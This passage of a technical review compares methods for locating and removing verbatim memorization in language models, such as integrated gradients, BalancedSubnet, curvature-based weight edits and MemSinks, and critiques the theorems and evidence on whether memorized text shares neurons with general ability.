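$$0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.83 \quad\text{for A, and}\quad 0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 4 = +0.2 \quad\text{for B.}$$

BalancedSubnet would therefore remove A and keep B. A method that used only the memorized text would remove B first, because B matters more for reciting it. IG has this limitation too, whether it scores neurons or weights.

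Subnet is the same method without the term for ordinary text, so comparing it with BalancedSubnet comes close to isolating the effect of that term. On the backdoor in the number model, both methods removed nearly all of it, but accuracy fell to 61.6% with Subnet and stayed at 96.8% with BalancedSubnet. But using ordinary text isn't enough by itself. Greedy, an earlier method from Maini and colleagues, also uses it but removes one weight at a time according to gradients, and it left 98.6% of the same backdoor.

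If the only aim is to stop the recitation, further training can work better than any of these methods. Five more passes over clean data removed all the artifacts in all four settings without reducing accuracy or raising perplexity. This took about an hour on the Wikipedia models.

### The Pythia tests

Sakarvadia and colleagues then tested Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B on the memorized passages that Chang and colleagues had collected. They left out IG because it needed too much time or memory, so these tests don't compare it directly with the other methods. They also used a stricter test of memorization, which required the model to reproduce the suffix exactly. Before any removal, only 53% of the passages met this standard in the smaller model.

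| | Pythia 2.8B, memorized | Pythia 2.8B, perplexity | Pythia 6.9B, memorized | Pythia 6.9B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activations | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy (weights) | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet (weights) | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
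| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

BalancedSubnet had the best overall trade-off between removing memorized text and limiting damage to the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues attribute its success partly to removing single weights instead of whole neurons, but the other results do not clearly support this. Subnet and Activations both ignore ordinary text, yet in Pythia 2.8B, Activations removed slightly more memorized text and did less damage, even though it ablates whole neurons. In the Pythia models, Subnet and BalancedSubnet also removed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights, while most of the other weight-level methods removed less than 0.01%.

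The results also depend heavily on the settings. Zhang and colleagues started with the same 89.3% of passages memorized in Pythia 6.9B, but after BalancedSubnet 86.7% were still memorized, and perplexity was 17.2. They probably used settings that favoured low perplexity over removing memorized text.

### Removing directions of low curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed *directions*, which are patterns of change across many weights at once, instead of single weights. They chose the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. They did not use any particular passage to make this choice.

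For a single memorized text, some directions in weight space have very high curvature, because small changes to the weights along them stop the model from reciting the text. These directions differ from text to text, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that every text uses stand out. For example, a direction with a curvature of 50 for one text and 0 for 999 others has an average of 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all of them has an average of 1.

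Calculating the curvature of a large model exactly is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and recorded two things for each weight matrix $W$: the activations entering it and the gradients at its output. From these they derived a set of input directions $a_j$ and a set of output directions $u_i$, and rewrote the matrix as

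$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i a_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\mu_j$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the size of each component, $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical text activates the input direction, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers.

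The table gives the share of passages that the model still recited exactly. The first set of passages comes from the model's pretraining data. The second consists of historical quotations that the researchers did not use to train or tune any of the methods.

| | Pretraining passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
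| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Removing weak components (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The last row shows a simpler edit that removes the weakest components of a matrix without measuring curvature. It did almost as well in this model, but in the smaller 1-billion-parameter model it left 40% of the quotations, while the curvature edit left 28%. BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three in the smaller model.

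According to Merullo and colleagues, the pretraining passages in the table were separate from the set they gave BalancedSubnet to forget. If so, BalancedSubnet also suppressed many passages outside that set, and the weights it removed cannot be specific to the set. But Goodfire's own explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes the passages in the table as part of BalancedSubnet's training data, in which case this conclusion does not follow.

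The curvature edit did the most harm to arithmetic and recall of facts. The model kept 66% to 74% of its original performance on mathematics, and 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. It kept 93% to 99% when the answer was in the prompt, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Rare facts suffered more than common ones. Accuracy at naming the head of a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed. Low curvature therefore marks anything that few texts use, including much that is worth keeping. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, but this does not show that arithmetic suffered so much more than logic. Chang and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues measured damage to general ability by loss or perplexity on other text, so they could have missed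 similar declines in specific abilities after ablating the neurons IG identified.

The edit also depends partly on known memorized text, because the researchers used a small set of it to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. The choice of layer can be decisive. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated curvature exactly, layer by layer, in small image classifiers that had memorized 500 images of random noise. Keeping about 45 high-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on real images, but accuracy on the noise fell below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and accuracy on noise rose and fell together, however many directions they kept. In classifiers trained with some wrong labels, memorization was also easier to separate from generalization when they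 measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. They stress that the method can't make a network forget a chosen example.

### Separating the unit from the objective

Unlike IG, BalancedSubnet removes weights instead of neurons, learns the whole set together instead of scoring each component, and uses text that the model should keep. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues is meant to lower accuracy on other memorized passages, a result that counts as damage in DEL.

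The third difference looks more important than the first. Adding ordinary text to Subnet greatly reduced the damage, while neuron-level methods sometimes matched weight-level ones. Removing much larger units can also work when ordinary text is used to choose them. In GPT-2 XL, each attention head has about 410,000 weights, compared with 3,200 for a neuron. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 of the 1,200 heads, choosing them only by their effect on Wikipedia text. The model then reproduced 473 sequences from 32 tokens of context, down from 5,540, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2.

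A direct test would keep the unit fixed and change only the objective. For example, *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores each neuron on both kinds of text and uses

$$\tilde{s}_j = \max\big(s_j^{\text{forget}} - s_j^{\text{keep}},\ 0\big)$$

so a neuron that matters more for the text to keep scores zero. Researchers could apply the same subtraction to IG scores and repeat the experiment on canaries and stories. If the damage from removing stories fell sharply, the original IG score was at fault more than the neuron as a unit.

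The opposite test would keep IG and change the unit, which takes little extra work. The outgoing weight $V_{ji}$ of neuron $i$ contributes $V_{ji}h_i$ to coordinate $j$ of the block's output $o = Vh$. At a single token position, scaling all these weights up from zero produces the same outputs as scaling all the activations, so the neuron's IG score is the sum of its weights' scores:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ji}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{ji} = V_{ji}h_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha o)}{\partial o_j}\,d\alpha$$

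Here $P$ is the probability of the correct token as a function of the block's output. If two groups of a neuron's weights have total scores of 0.30 and −0.28, the neuron scores only 0.02 and ranks low, even though the first group strongly supports the memorized token. Sakarvadia and colleagues did not test IG on weights. The models from *LACUNA*, which store private details in known single weights, would suit that test.

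## Whether natural text is stored in shared neurons

Methods like BalancedSubnet, which use ordinary text to decide what to remove, can limit the damage only if some of the components behind a memorized passage do little else. Ghosal and colleagues argue that few such components may exist for natural text, because a model that memorizes a repeated story reuses the components it already has for names, dialogue and plots. They call this *mechanistic entanglement* and support their argument with a theorem about a simplified network and experiments that change how a model trains.

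### The theorem for linear networks

The theorem concerns a two-layer linear network $f(x) = W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}x$, which behaves like a single matrix $W = W_{\text{proj}}W_{\text{fc}}$. The network trains on many examples that appear once and one that appears repeatedly. Each input has a *semantic* part, whose features are useful for many texts, and a *memorization* part, whose features identify a particular text.

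Let $W^*$ be the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) that fits all the once-seen examples perfectly. The repeated input is $a + m$, where $a$ is its semantic part and $m$ its memorization part. Let $\Delta$ be the correct output for this input minus the output of $W^*$. The network can memorize the example in two ways.

The disentangled solution is $W_{\text{dis}} = W^* + \Delta m^{\top}$. The added term responds only to $m$, which no other example shares, so subtracting it would erase the memorized example and leave every other output unchanged.

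The entangled solution $W_{\text{ent}}$ modifies $W^*$ itself. Any matrix is a sum of components $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, each of which maps an input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. If $W^*$ has $r$ components, the entangled solution may change their output directions and raise each strength by up to $\lVert\Delta\rVert/(r+1)$. It also adds one new component, whose strength is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert/(r+1)$.

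An earlier result about such networks states that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the smallest matrix that fits the training data. The proof therefore only has to compare two norms:

1. The added term in $W_{\text{dis}}$ is perpendicular to $W^*$, so the squared norms add up: $\lVert W_{\text{dis}}\rVert^2 = \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$.
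2. The squared norm of $W_{\text{ent}}$ is the sum of its squared strengths. With $\delta = \lVert\Delta\rVert/(r+1)$, this is at most $\sum_i(\sigma_i + \delta)^2 + \delta^2$.
3. Expanding the squares gives $\lVert W^*\rVert^2 + 2\delta\sum_i\sigma_i + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(r+1)$.
4. If every $\sigma_i$ is below $1/(2r)$, their sum is below one half. If $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is also above 1, the middle term is less than $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(r+1)$.
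5. Therefore $\lVert W_{\text{ent}}\rVert^2 < \lVert W^*\rVert^2 + 2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(r+1)$, which is smaller than $\lVert W_{\text{dis}}\rVert^2$ when $r$ is greater than 2.

For example, let $r = 3$, $\lVert\Delta\rVert = 2$ and every $\sigma_i = 0.1$. The squared norm is 4.03 for the disentangled solution and at most 1.33 for the entangled one. Squaring counts one large change more heavily than several small ones, so spreading the correction over many components appears to reduce the norm. Since $W_{\text{dis}}$ is not the smallest solution, gradient flow should not converge to it.

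The proof makes these assumptions:

- The network is linear and trains with squared loss. At the start, $W_{\text{proj}}$ is zero and $W_{\text{fc}}$ is a scaled matrix with perpendicular rows.
- The memorization part of the repeated input has length 1 and is perpendicular to the memorization parts of all other inputs.
- $W^*$ reads only the semantic part of the input. It has more than two components, all of them weak.
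- The correction $\Delta$ is longer than 1 and perpendicular to every output that $W^*$ can produce.

### A gap in the proof

The appendix contains several slips. The definition of the disentangled solution places the memorization direction in the semantic subspace, but the argument requires it to be in the memorization subspace. The letter $k$ stands for both the number of repetitions and the number of components. The theorem also requires the repeated example to be "natural", which Ghosal and colleagues never define for this setting.

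A more serious problem, which they do not discuss, is that no matrix seems to fit their definition of an entangled solution. Such a matrix must fit the once-seen examples perfectly, so it must agree with $W^*$ on all of them. Because $W^*$ is the smallest matrix that fits these examples, its input directions are all combinations of their inputs. The components of $W^*$ therefore cannot change, and the new component must supply the whole correction. But the definition limits the new component's strength to $\lVert\Delta\rVert/(r+1)$, which is enough only if the repeated input has length at least $r+1$, and the proof assumes inputs of length 1. Step 5 therefore compares the disentangled solution with one that does not seem to exist.

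Suppose the network has four input features, A, B, C and D. Three once-seen examples contain A, B and C respectively, and the repeated example contains A and D. The once-seen examples fix the network's response to A, B and C, so D must supply the whole correction. $W_{\text{dis}}$ is then the only perfect fit, and gradient flow converges to it, which the theorem rules out. The theorem could hold only if a definition of "natural" excluded this case.

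Its conclusion does hold if the repeated example also contains a fifth feature, E, which is semantic but absent from the once-seen examples. The smallest solution then divides the correction equally between D and E, which adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2$ to the squared norm instead of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Removing the memorized example could therefore change the network's response to later texts that contain E. But this entanglement arises because the once-seen examples lack E, and a repeated children's story among thousands of similar stories has few features that the others lack.

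The theorem therefore doesn't explain why canaries are easier to remove. A canary with no semantic part would lead to the disentangled solution, but so would a typical story whose semantic features all appear in other examples.

Even a corrected version would provide little evidence about neurons, because it concerns directions in the input, and many different hidden layers produce the same matrix $W$. One network could represent the direction $m$ with a dedicated neuron, while another with identical outputs could spread it over every neuron. Transformers also have nonlinear layers, and their training usually stops well before they fit all the data.

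That last difference still allows a weaker argument. With squared loss, each update on the repeated example changes the response to all its features, including A. Later updates on other examples that contain A undo this change, but only gradually. If training stops early, some of the memorization may remain in the shared features. Entanglement would then result from unfinished training, even if the final solution did not favor it.

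### Forcing separation with gradient masks

If standard training mixes memorization with general ability, one remedy is to separate them from the start. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each feed-forward layer of their TinyStories model into a memorization group and a general group. Repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons' weights, and all other stories updated only the general neurons' weights. All the neurons remained active on every story.

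This worked badly. The model had a considerably higher validation loss than a standard model even with all its neurons in place. Removing the memorization neurons raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training went on.

The validation loss was probably poor because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories, which made up 39% of the training sequences. The masks in *LACUNA* were less strict, since ordinary text could change any weight, and those models lost little general ability. The poor loss is therefore evidence against this particular way of dividing the neurons, not against separate storage in general.

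Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to *co-adaptation*. The masks block gradients, but the memorization neurons still contribute to the output on ordinary stories, and the general neurons learn to correct the remaining error. For example, if the right output is 1.0 and the memorization neurons supply 0.3, the general neurons learn to supply 0.7. Removing the memorization neurons then leaves an output of 0.7, even though ordinary stories never updated those neurons.

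A second theorem describes this effect in a linear network that sees the memorized example once and then takes $N$ steps on other data. The outputs of the network after removal and of a network that never saw the example differ by at least

$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\lVert x\rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two inputs. The main text simplifies this to a bound that grows in proportion to $N$, but the full expression rises only until $N$ is about $1/\gamma$ and then shrinks towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factor $N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. The theorem therefore supports the existence of co-adaptation, but the evidence that it keeps growing comes only from the experiment.

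Co-adaptation also complicates the case for entanglement. In the masked model, the repeated stories had changed only the memorization neurons, yet ablating those neurons still harmed the model on other stories. Part of the harm may come from losing general English that the neurons learned from the repeated stories, and part from other neurons' dependence on them. So a rise in validation loss after ablation does not prove that a model stored the memorized text in its general-purpose neurons. The same caution applies to the damage from using IG to remove repeated stories.

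### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues then tried a less rigid design, *MemSinks*. In the TinyStories model, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are shared and active on every sequence. The other 30% form a pool of *memorization sinks*. Each training sequence has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the sequence appears and switches off the rest. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each sequence uses about 2,870 shared neurons and 370 sinks. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

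The design relies on general patterns lasting longer than the details of a particular story, because many sequences reinforce the patterns while updates on other text tend to erase the details. The shared neurons receive updates from every sequence, so they keep losing those details. A given sink is active for only about 30% of other sequences, so it keeps the details longer. As the sinks learn to predict the story, the loss on that story falls, which leaves less error to drive memorization in the shared neurons. The shared neurons also have less chance to learn to depend on any given sink, because it is usually off.

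A theorem for a simplified layer shows that $n$ updates on other texts lower the logit of the memorized token by at least $\gamma n\epsilon c_{\min}$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest similarity between the neuron activations on the memorized text and those on the other texts, and $c_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the predicted probabilities. The theorem assumes that none of the other texts has the same next token as the memorized text, which is unrealistic for natural language. Still, it suggests that updates on other texts erase more of a text's memorization when it activates the same neurons as they do.

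On TinyStories, the model without its sinks had about the same validation loss as a standard model and a much higher loss on the repeated stories. The method gave a better trade-off between forgetting and degradation than IG or Hard Concrete. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but isolated memorization less well at 50%. It also worked less well when each sequence switched on 70% of the pool, probably because the sinks then received too many updates from other text.

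The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens respectively. Most of the data was general web text and similar material, but it also included 5,000 TinyStories documents that were repeated. After standard training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. With MemSinks, removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap in both models. Validation loss was at least as good as in a model that saw each story only once, so the shared neurons had still learned from the repetitions.

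Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and unseen stories can leave much of the memorization in place. For example, if the loss is 2.0 on unseen stories and 0.01 on memorized ones, closing half the gap raises the loss on memorized stories to about 1.0. The typical probability of a correct token is then 37%, compared with 99% before removal and 14% for an unseen story. Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether an attacker could still extract the text.

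MemSinks shows that a model can learn from repeated natural text while keeping much of the verbatim detail in known neurons. Entanglement is therefore avoidable for natural text. The experiment doesn't show where a standard model keeps the same detail, and the method doesn't work on a model that has already finished training.

### Overwriting in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues examined models that trained in the ordinary way. They distinguished *recited* sequences, which occur more than five times in Pythia's training data, from *recollected* ones, which the model memorized from five or fewer copies. They excluded code and repetitive text, so most of the samples resembled natural language. For a given training update, they expressed each part's contribution to the change in a sequence's loss as

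$$-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $u$ is that part of the update and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the path of the update. The cosine measures alignment. If it is positive, the update improves the model's prediction of the sequence, and if it is negative, the update makes the prediction worse.

In Pythia 1B, the alignment between a sequence and an update on that same sequence was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for text that the model had not memorized. From step 256 onwards, updates on other training data were negatively aligned with recited sequences, increasingly so as training continued. Their alignment with recollected and unmemorized sequences stayed near zero for most of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrites recited text, which therefore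 needs many repetitions to stay memorized. The overwriting was weaker in larger models.

This supports part of the entanglement account. Other text can overwrite a recited passage only by changing weights that the passage depends on, so the two must share weights. But the negative sign suggests competition more than reuse. If a passage relied on the same computations as ordinary text, training on ordinary text should often help preserve it. Other training hardly disturbed the recollected sequences, so they are also a counterexample to a general claim about natural text.

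The researchers next looked for the parameters that had most lowered the loss on 64 memorized sequences. Setting about one in 50,000 of Pythia 1B's non-embedding parameters to zero stopped the model from reproducing the sequences. In the smaller ablations, the loss on control text changed by less than 0.1. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. In Pythia 1B, ablating a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, but it raised the control loss by about 0.25. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

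Removing so few parameters did little damage to the model, so recitation is unlikely to depend entirely on general language machinery. However, the scores were totals over all 64 sequences, and the test used the same sequences. The ablation may therefore disable a mechanism that helps the model recite text in general, without showing where the model stores any particular passage. Using IG to remove one passage while sparing the others is harder.

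Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is also spread across the attention mechanism, because removing different sets of attention heads had similar effects. They identified one set of heads that was not needed for Wikipedia text, and a different set using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing the 244 heads identified with LAMBADA from Pythia 6.9B cut the number of recited sequences from 20,000 to 7,222, while accuracy on LAMBADA fell only from 78.1% to 77.6%.

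Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured the gap in raw score between Pythia 2.8B's top two choices of token. Removing the heads selected with Wikipedia reduced this gap from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. The ability to recite therefore seems partly separable from the ability to predict ordinary text. But the other text was already less predictable, and they did not compare memorized passages with unmemorized ones of equal predictability.

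### Guessed and recalled text

A model may also complete a training passage exactly without having stored it separately. *Guess or Recall?* divides the passages that Pythia can complete into *guessed* and *recalled*. A passage counts as guessed if it continues a repeating or incrementing template, or if its suffix overlaps heavily with its prefix. One example is a series of drawing commands in which only the numbers change. The rest count as recalled, such as a news report with 783 copies in the training data.

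The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's class using only the model's attention patterns. The networks' lowest F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for any class was 89%, compared with 65% for an earlier scheme based partly on the number of copies, though that scheme had one more class to distinguish. Guessed passages depended on lower layers, where attention linked parts of the suffix to similar text in the prefix. Ablating the neurons behind such a passage would mostly damage the model's ability to continue patterns, because there may be little else to remove.

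*Guess or Recall?* calls the guessed share significant but gives no figure for it in the main text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) provide a rough range in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected sequences whose second 25 tokens the model could produce from the first 25. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences when they deleted only exact copies, but only about 1% when they deleted every window of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence.

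Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one, so most of the 40% were not guesses in the strict sense. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. That filter may also have removed text from which the model would have learned other patterns, so 1% could be too low. Still, most verbatim completions seem to depend on the model having seen the passage or something very close to it.

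Guessing can therefore explain only a small part of the difficulty with whole passages, and can't explain how a model reaches a loss near zero on a repeated story. Guessing matters more for individual tokens. According to *Guess or Recall?*, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that the prefix of a memorized passage triggers only some of the later tokens, and the model produces the rest with its general language ability. A repeated story, unlike a random canary, would then be partly recalled and partly guessed.

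### Separate storage and a poor ranking

This mixture suggests an alternative explanation for the results on stories. The details of a story could be in separate neurons, and IG could still rank them too low. Suppose a story has 50 tokens, of which the model could guess 40 and has memorized 10. A general-purpose neuron adds 0.05 to the probability of each guessable token, and a story-specific neuron adds 0.15 to the probability of each memorized one. Their average scores are

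$$\frac{40 \times 0.05}{50} = 0.04 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10 \times 0.15}{50} = 0.03$$

so IG ranks the general-purpose neuron first. Ablating it harms other stories and leaves the memorized details in place. In a canary of 50 random tokens, the general-purpose neuron would contribute almost nothing and the canary-specific neuron would rank first. The contrast between canaries and stories could therefore arise without any shared storage of the memorized details.

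This explanation is plausible because IG missed most of the correct neurons for injected sentences in the larger models. BalancedSubnet's advantage over methods that ignore ordinary text also supports the explanation.

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used a variant of IG to score the connections between components of a small model, GPT-Neo 125M. It compared prompts that were about to lead into a memorized Wikipedia passage with similar prompts, so that features shared by both would receive little credit. At most 5% of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85% of the model's behaviour on these tasks. The connections that could stop recitation also did so for code, emails and web text, so they probably belong to a general mechanism for recitation. As in Pythia, recitation seems partly separable, but this result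 is weaker evidence that individual passages are separable.

The fault may also lie in ablation itself. Hakimi and colleagues found that editing the value vectors of selected neurons suppressed memorized text much more effectively than setting the neurons to zero. But with at most five edits per passage, OLMo 7B also lost 19% of its previously correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts, and with at most 20, it lost 53%. Individual edits hardly affected broader tests, but after accumulated edits for 100 passages, perplexity rose from about 17 to about 69 on average. The damage to particular tokens suggests that a memorized passage and ordinary text often share the neurons that promote a given word. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues harmed arithmetic and factual recall, which is further evidence of some overlap.

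The current evidence favours the view that natural text is stored partly in shared neurons. The overwriting in Pythia and the damage to shared tokens are the best evidence that natural text uses shared parameters. MemSinks and the small ablations in Pythia show that this sharing is avoidable and only partial. The IG results on repeated stories are compatible with both shared and separate storage, because nobody knows where the tested models store the stories.

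A model trained with MemSinks would allow a more direct test. For each repeated story, researchers could switch on its assigned sinks and run IG on all the active neurons. The sinks make up about 11% of the active neurons in each layer, and removing them erases much of the memorization. If IG ranked the sinks near the top, its failure on standard models would more likely reflect shared storage. If IG still ranked the shared neurons higher, its ranking would be wrong even when separate neurons store much of the memorized text.

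## Limits of the score itself

Some of IG's problems would remain even if a model stored each memorized text in its own neurons. They come from what the score measures, where the path starts, and how researchers use the scores to choose which neurons to ablate.

### Contribution without specificity

An IG score measures how much a neuron contributes to one output, regardless of what else the neuron does. Suppose the probability of a memorized token depends on three neurons through

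$$F = h_3\,(h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2)$$

and all three activations are 1. Neurons 1 and 2 each store the token, and either is enough. Neuron 3 serves all text. With a baseline of zero, every activation equals $\alpha$ along the path, so the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac16, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_3 = \int_0^1 (2\alpha - \alpha^2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac23$$

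They add up to 1, as *completeness* requires, but the shared neuron ranks first. Ablating it stops the recitation and damages every other text as well. Now let $G = h_3$ be the output on an ordinary text, where neuron 3 is equally active. Subtracting the scores for $G$ reverses the order:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG on the memorized text | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| IG on the ordinary text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
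| Difference | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

Ablating neurons 1 and 2 reduces $F$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $G$ at 1. The subtraction depends on scale. If $G$ were $0.4h_3$, neuron 3 would have a difference of 0.27 and still rank first. Dividing the difference by the combined size of the two scores, as JEPA-PRUNE does with its control input, would put neuron 3 last in this case too.

A control text helps with ranking only if it influences the score itself. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) searched for the weights behind memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M. Its objective rewards a higher loss on a memorized paragraph and penalizes any change in the model's predictions on paragraphs it has not memorized. The researchers picked the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients and trained only those for ten steps. This removed more of the memorized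 text than training all the weights, and disturbed other text less. Training a random 0.1% did not work.

If the gradients were taken before any weights were changed, the control paragraphs had no influence on which weights were picked. The penalty for changing the model's predictions on those paragraphs is at its minimum before any change, so its gradient is zero. The control text could only guide the training that followed. Subtracting IG scores avoids this problem because IG measures a neuron's contribution to the ordinary text rather than a change from the model's current predictions.

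### The baseline and the path

With a baseline of zero, much of the path runs through states the model may never enter when it processes text. A neuron can get a high score from those states even if it has little effect at full activation, which may explain the results for facts in GPT-2 Small.

Zero is also an unusual value for a neuron that is active on nearly all text. Suppose the output is a weighted sum in which neurons A and B each have a weight of 0.1. Neuron A has an activation of 3.0 on the memorized passage and 2.9 on average. Neuron B has an activation of 1.0 on the passage and 0 on average. With a baseline of zero, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.10. With average activations as the baseline, A scores 0.01 and B still scores 0.10, so the ranking reverses.

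Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, rejected the zero baseline because a neuron with zero activation still carries information. They replaced one word of the prompt at a time with a mask or end-of-sequence token, used the resulting representations as baselines and summed the scores. They also averaged over paraphrases and seven languages, and penalized neurons whose scores varied. Erasing facts from Llama 3 8B with this method succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 50% for an earlier IG method and 41% for random neurons.

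The baseline may have had little to do with this improvement, because the earlier method did not use a zero baseline either. Cao and colleagues found that removing the adjustment for paraphrases reduced the effect on Llama 3 by about 15%, and removing the one for languages reduced it by about 8%, but they did not test a version with a zero baseline. The erasures were also far from selective, since the model gave the same answer as before to only 7% to 10% of unrelated questions with all three ways of choosing neurons.

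More direct evidence comes from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their benchmark normally replaces a component's activation with its value on a second prompt, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. When they used zeros instead, the gradient methods that had done well did much worse, including expected gradients, which estimates IG from randomly chosen points on the path. The zeros changed the test as well as the scores, so part of the decline may reflect a harder test.

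The shape of the path seems to matter less. Arora and colleagues found that conductance, which follows the activations along a curved path, agreed closely with a simpler version that multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. For memorized text, a natural alternative to a zero baseline would be the activations on a similar passage that the model has not memorized.

### Choosing neurons to remove together

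Even correct scores for individual neurons do not determine the best set to ablate. Suppose

$$F = 0.6\,(h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2) + 0.2h_3 + 0.2h_4$$

with all activations at 1. The IG scores are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If an experimenter can ablate only one neuron, the best choice is neuron 3 or 4, which lowers the output by 0.2, whereas ablating neuron 1 does nothing. With two neurons to ablate, the best choice is 1 and 2, which lowers the output by 0.6. No single ranking gives the best set at both sizes.

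This may be a small problem in practice. Arora and colleagues trained separate masks of different sizes and found that the larger sets contained, on average, 97% of the smaller set with one method and 90% with another. These masks selected attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks to keep, so the overlap could be lower for sets of neurons to ablate.

Their own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns a single ranking for all sizes at once. Each component has a score $s_i$, initially zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number $k$ of components to keep and gives component $i$ a mask value

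$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the mask values add up to $k$. With four scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and $k = 2$, for example, the constant is 0 and the mask values are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. The model then runs with each activation blended between its normal value and its value on the second prompt, and the method adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer.

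IG is closely related to the first step of this training. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of ordinary gradient descent are IG scores minus their average, except that the middle of the path gets extra weight. With a particular distribution of $k$, the extra weight disappears. All the components start with equal masks, as in IG, but the masks diverge as training continues, and each component's score comes to depend on which others the method tends to keep.

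The table below compares the methods on feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is an average over four grammar and four arithmetic tasks, calculated from the published results. To test a ranking, the researchers keep the top neurons and replace the activations of the rest. *CPR* measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over set sizes from 0.1% to 100%. It can exceed 1 and depends mostly on the large sets. *Compactness* measures how often the model still prefers the right answer to the wrong one, and gives small sets much more weight.

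| | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Node Pruning, a Hard Concrete mask | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| DBM, a gradually sharpened mask | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, all sizes equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small sizes favoured | 3.90 | 0.62 |

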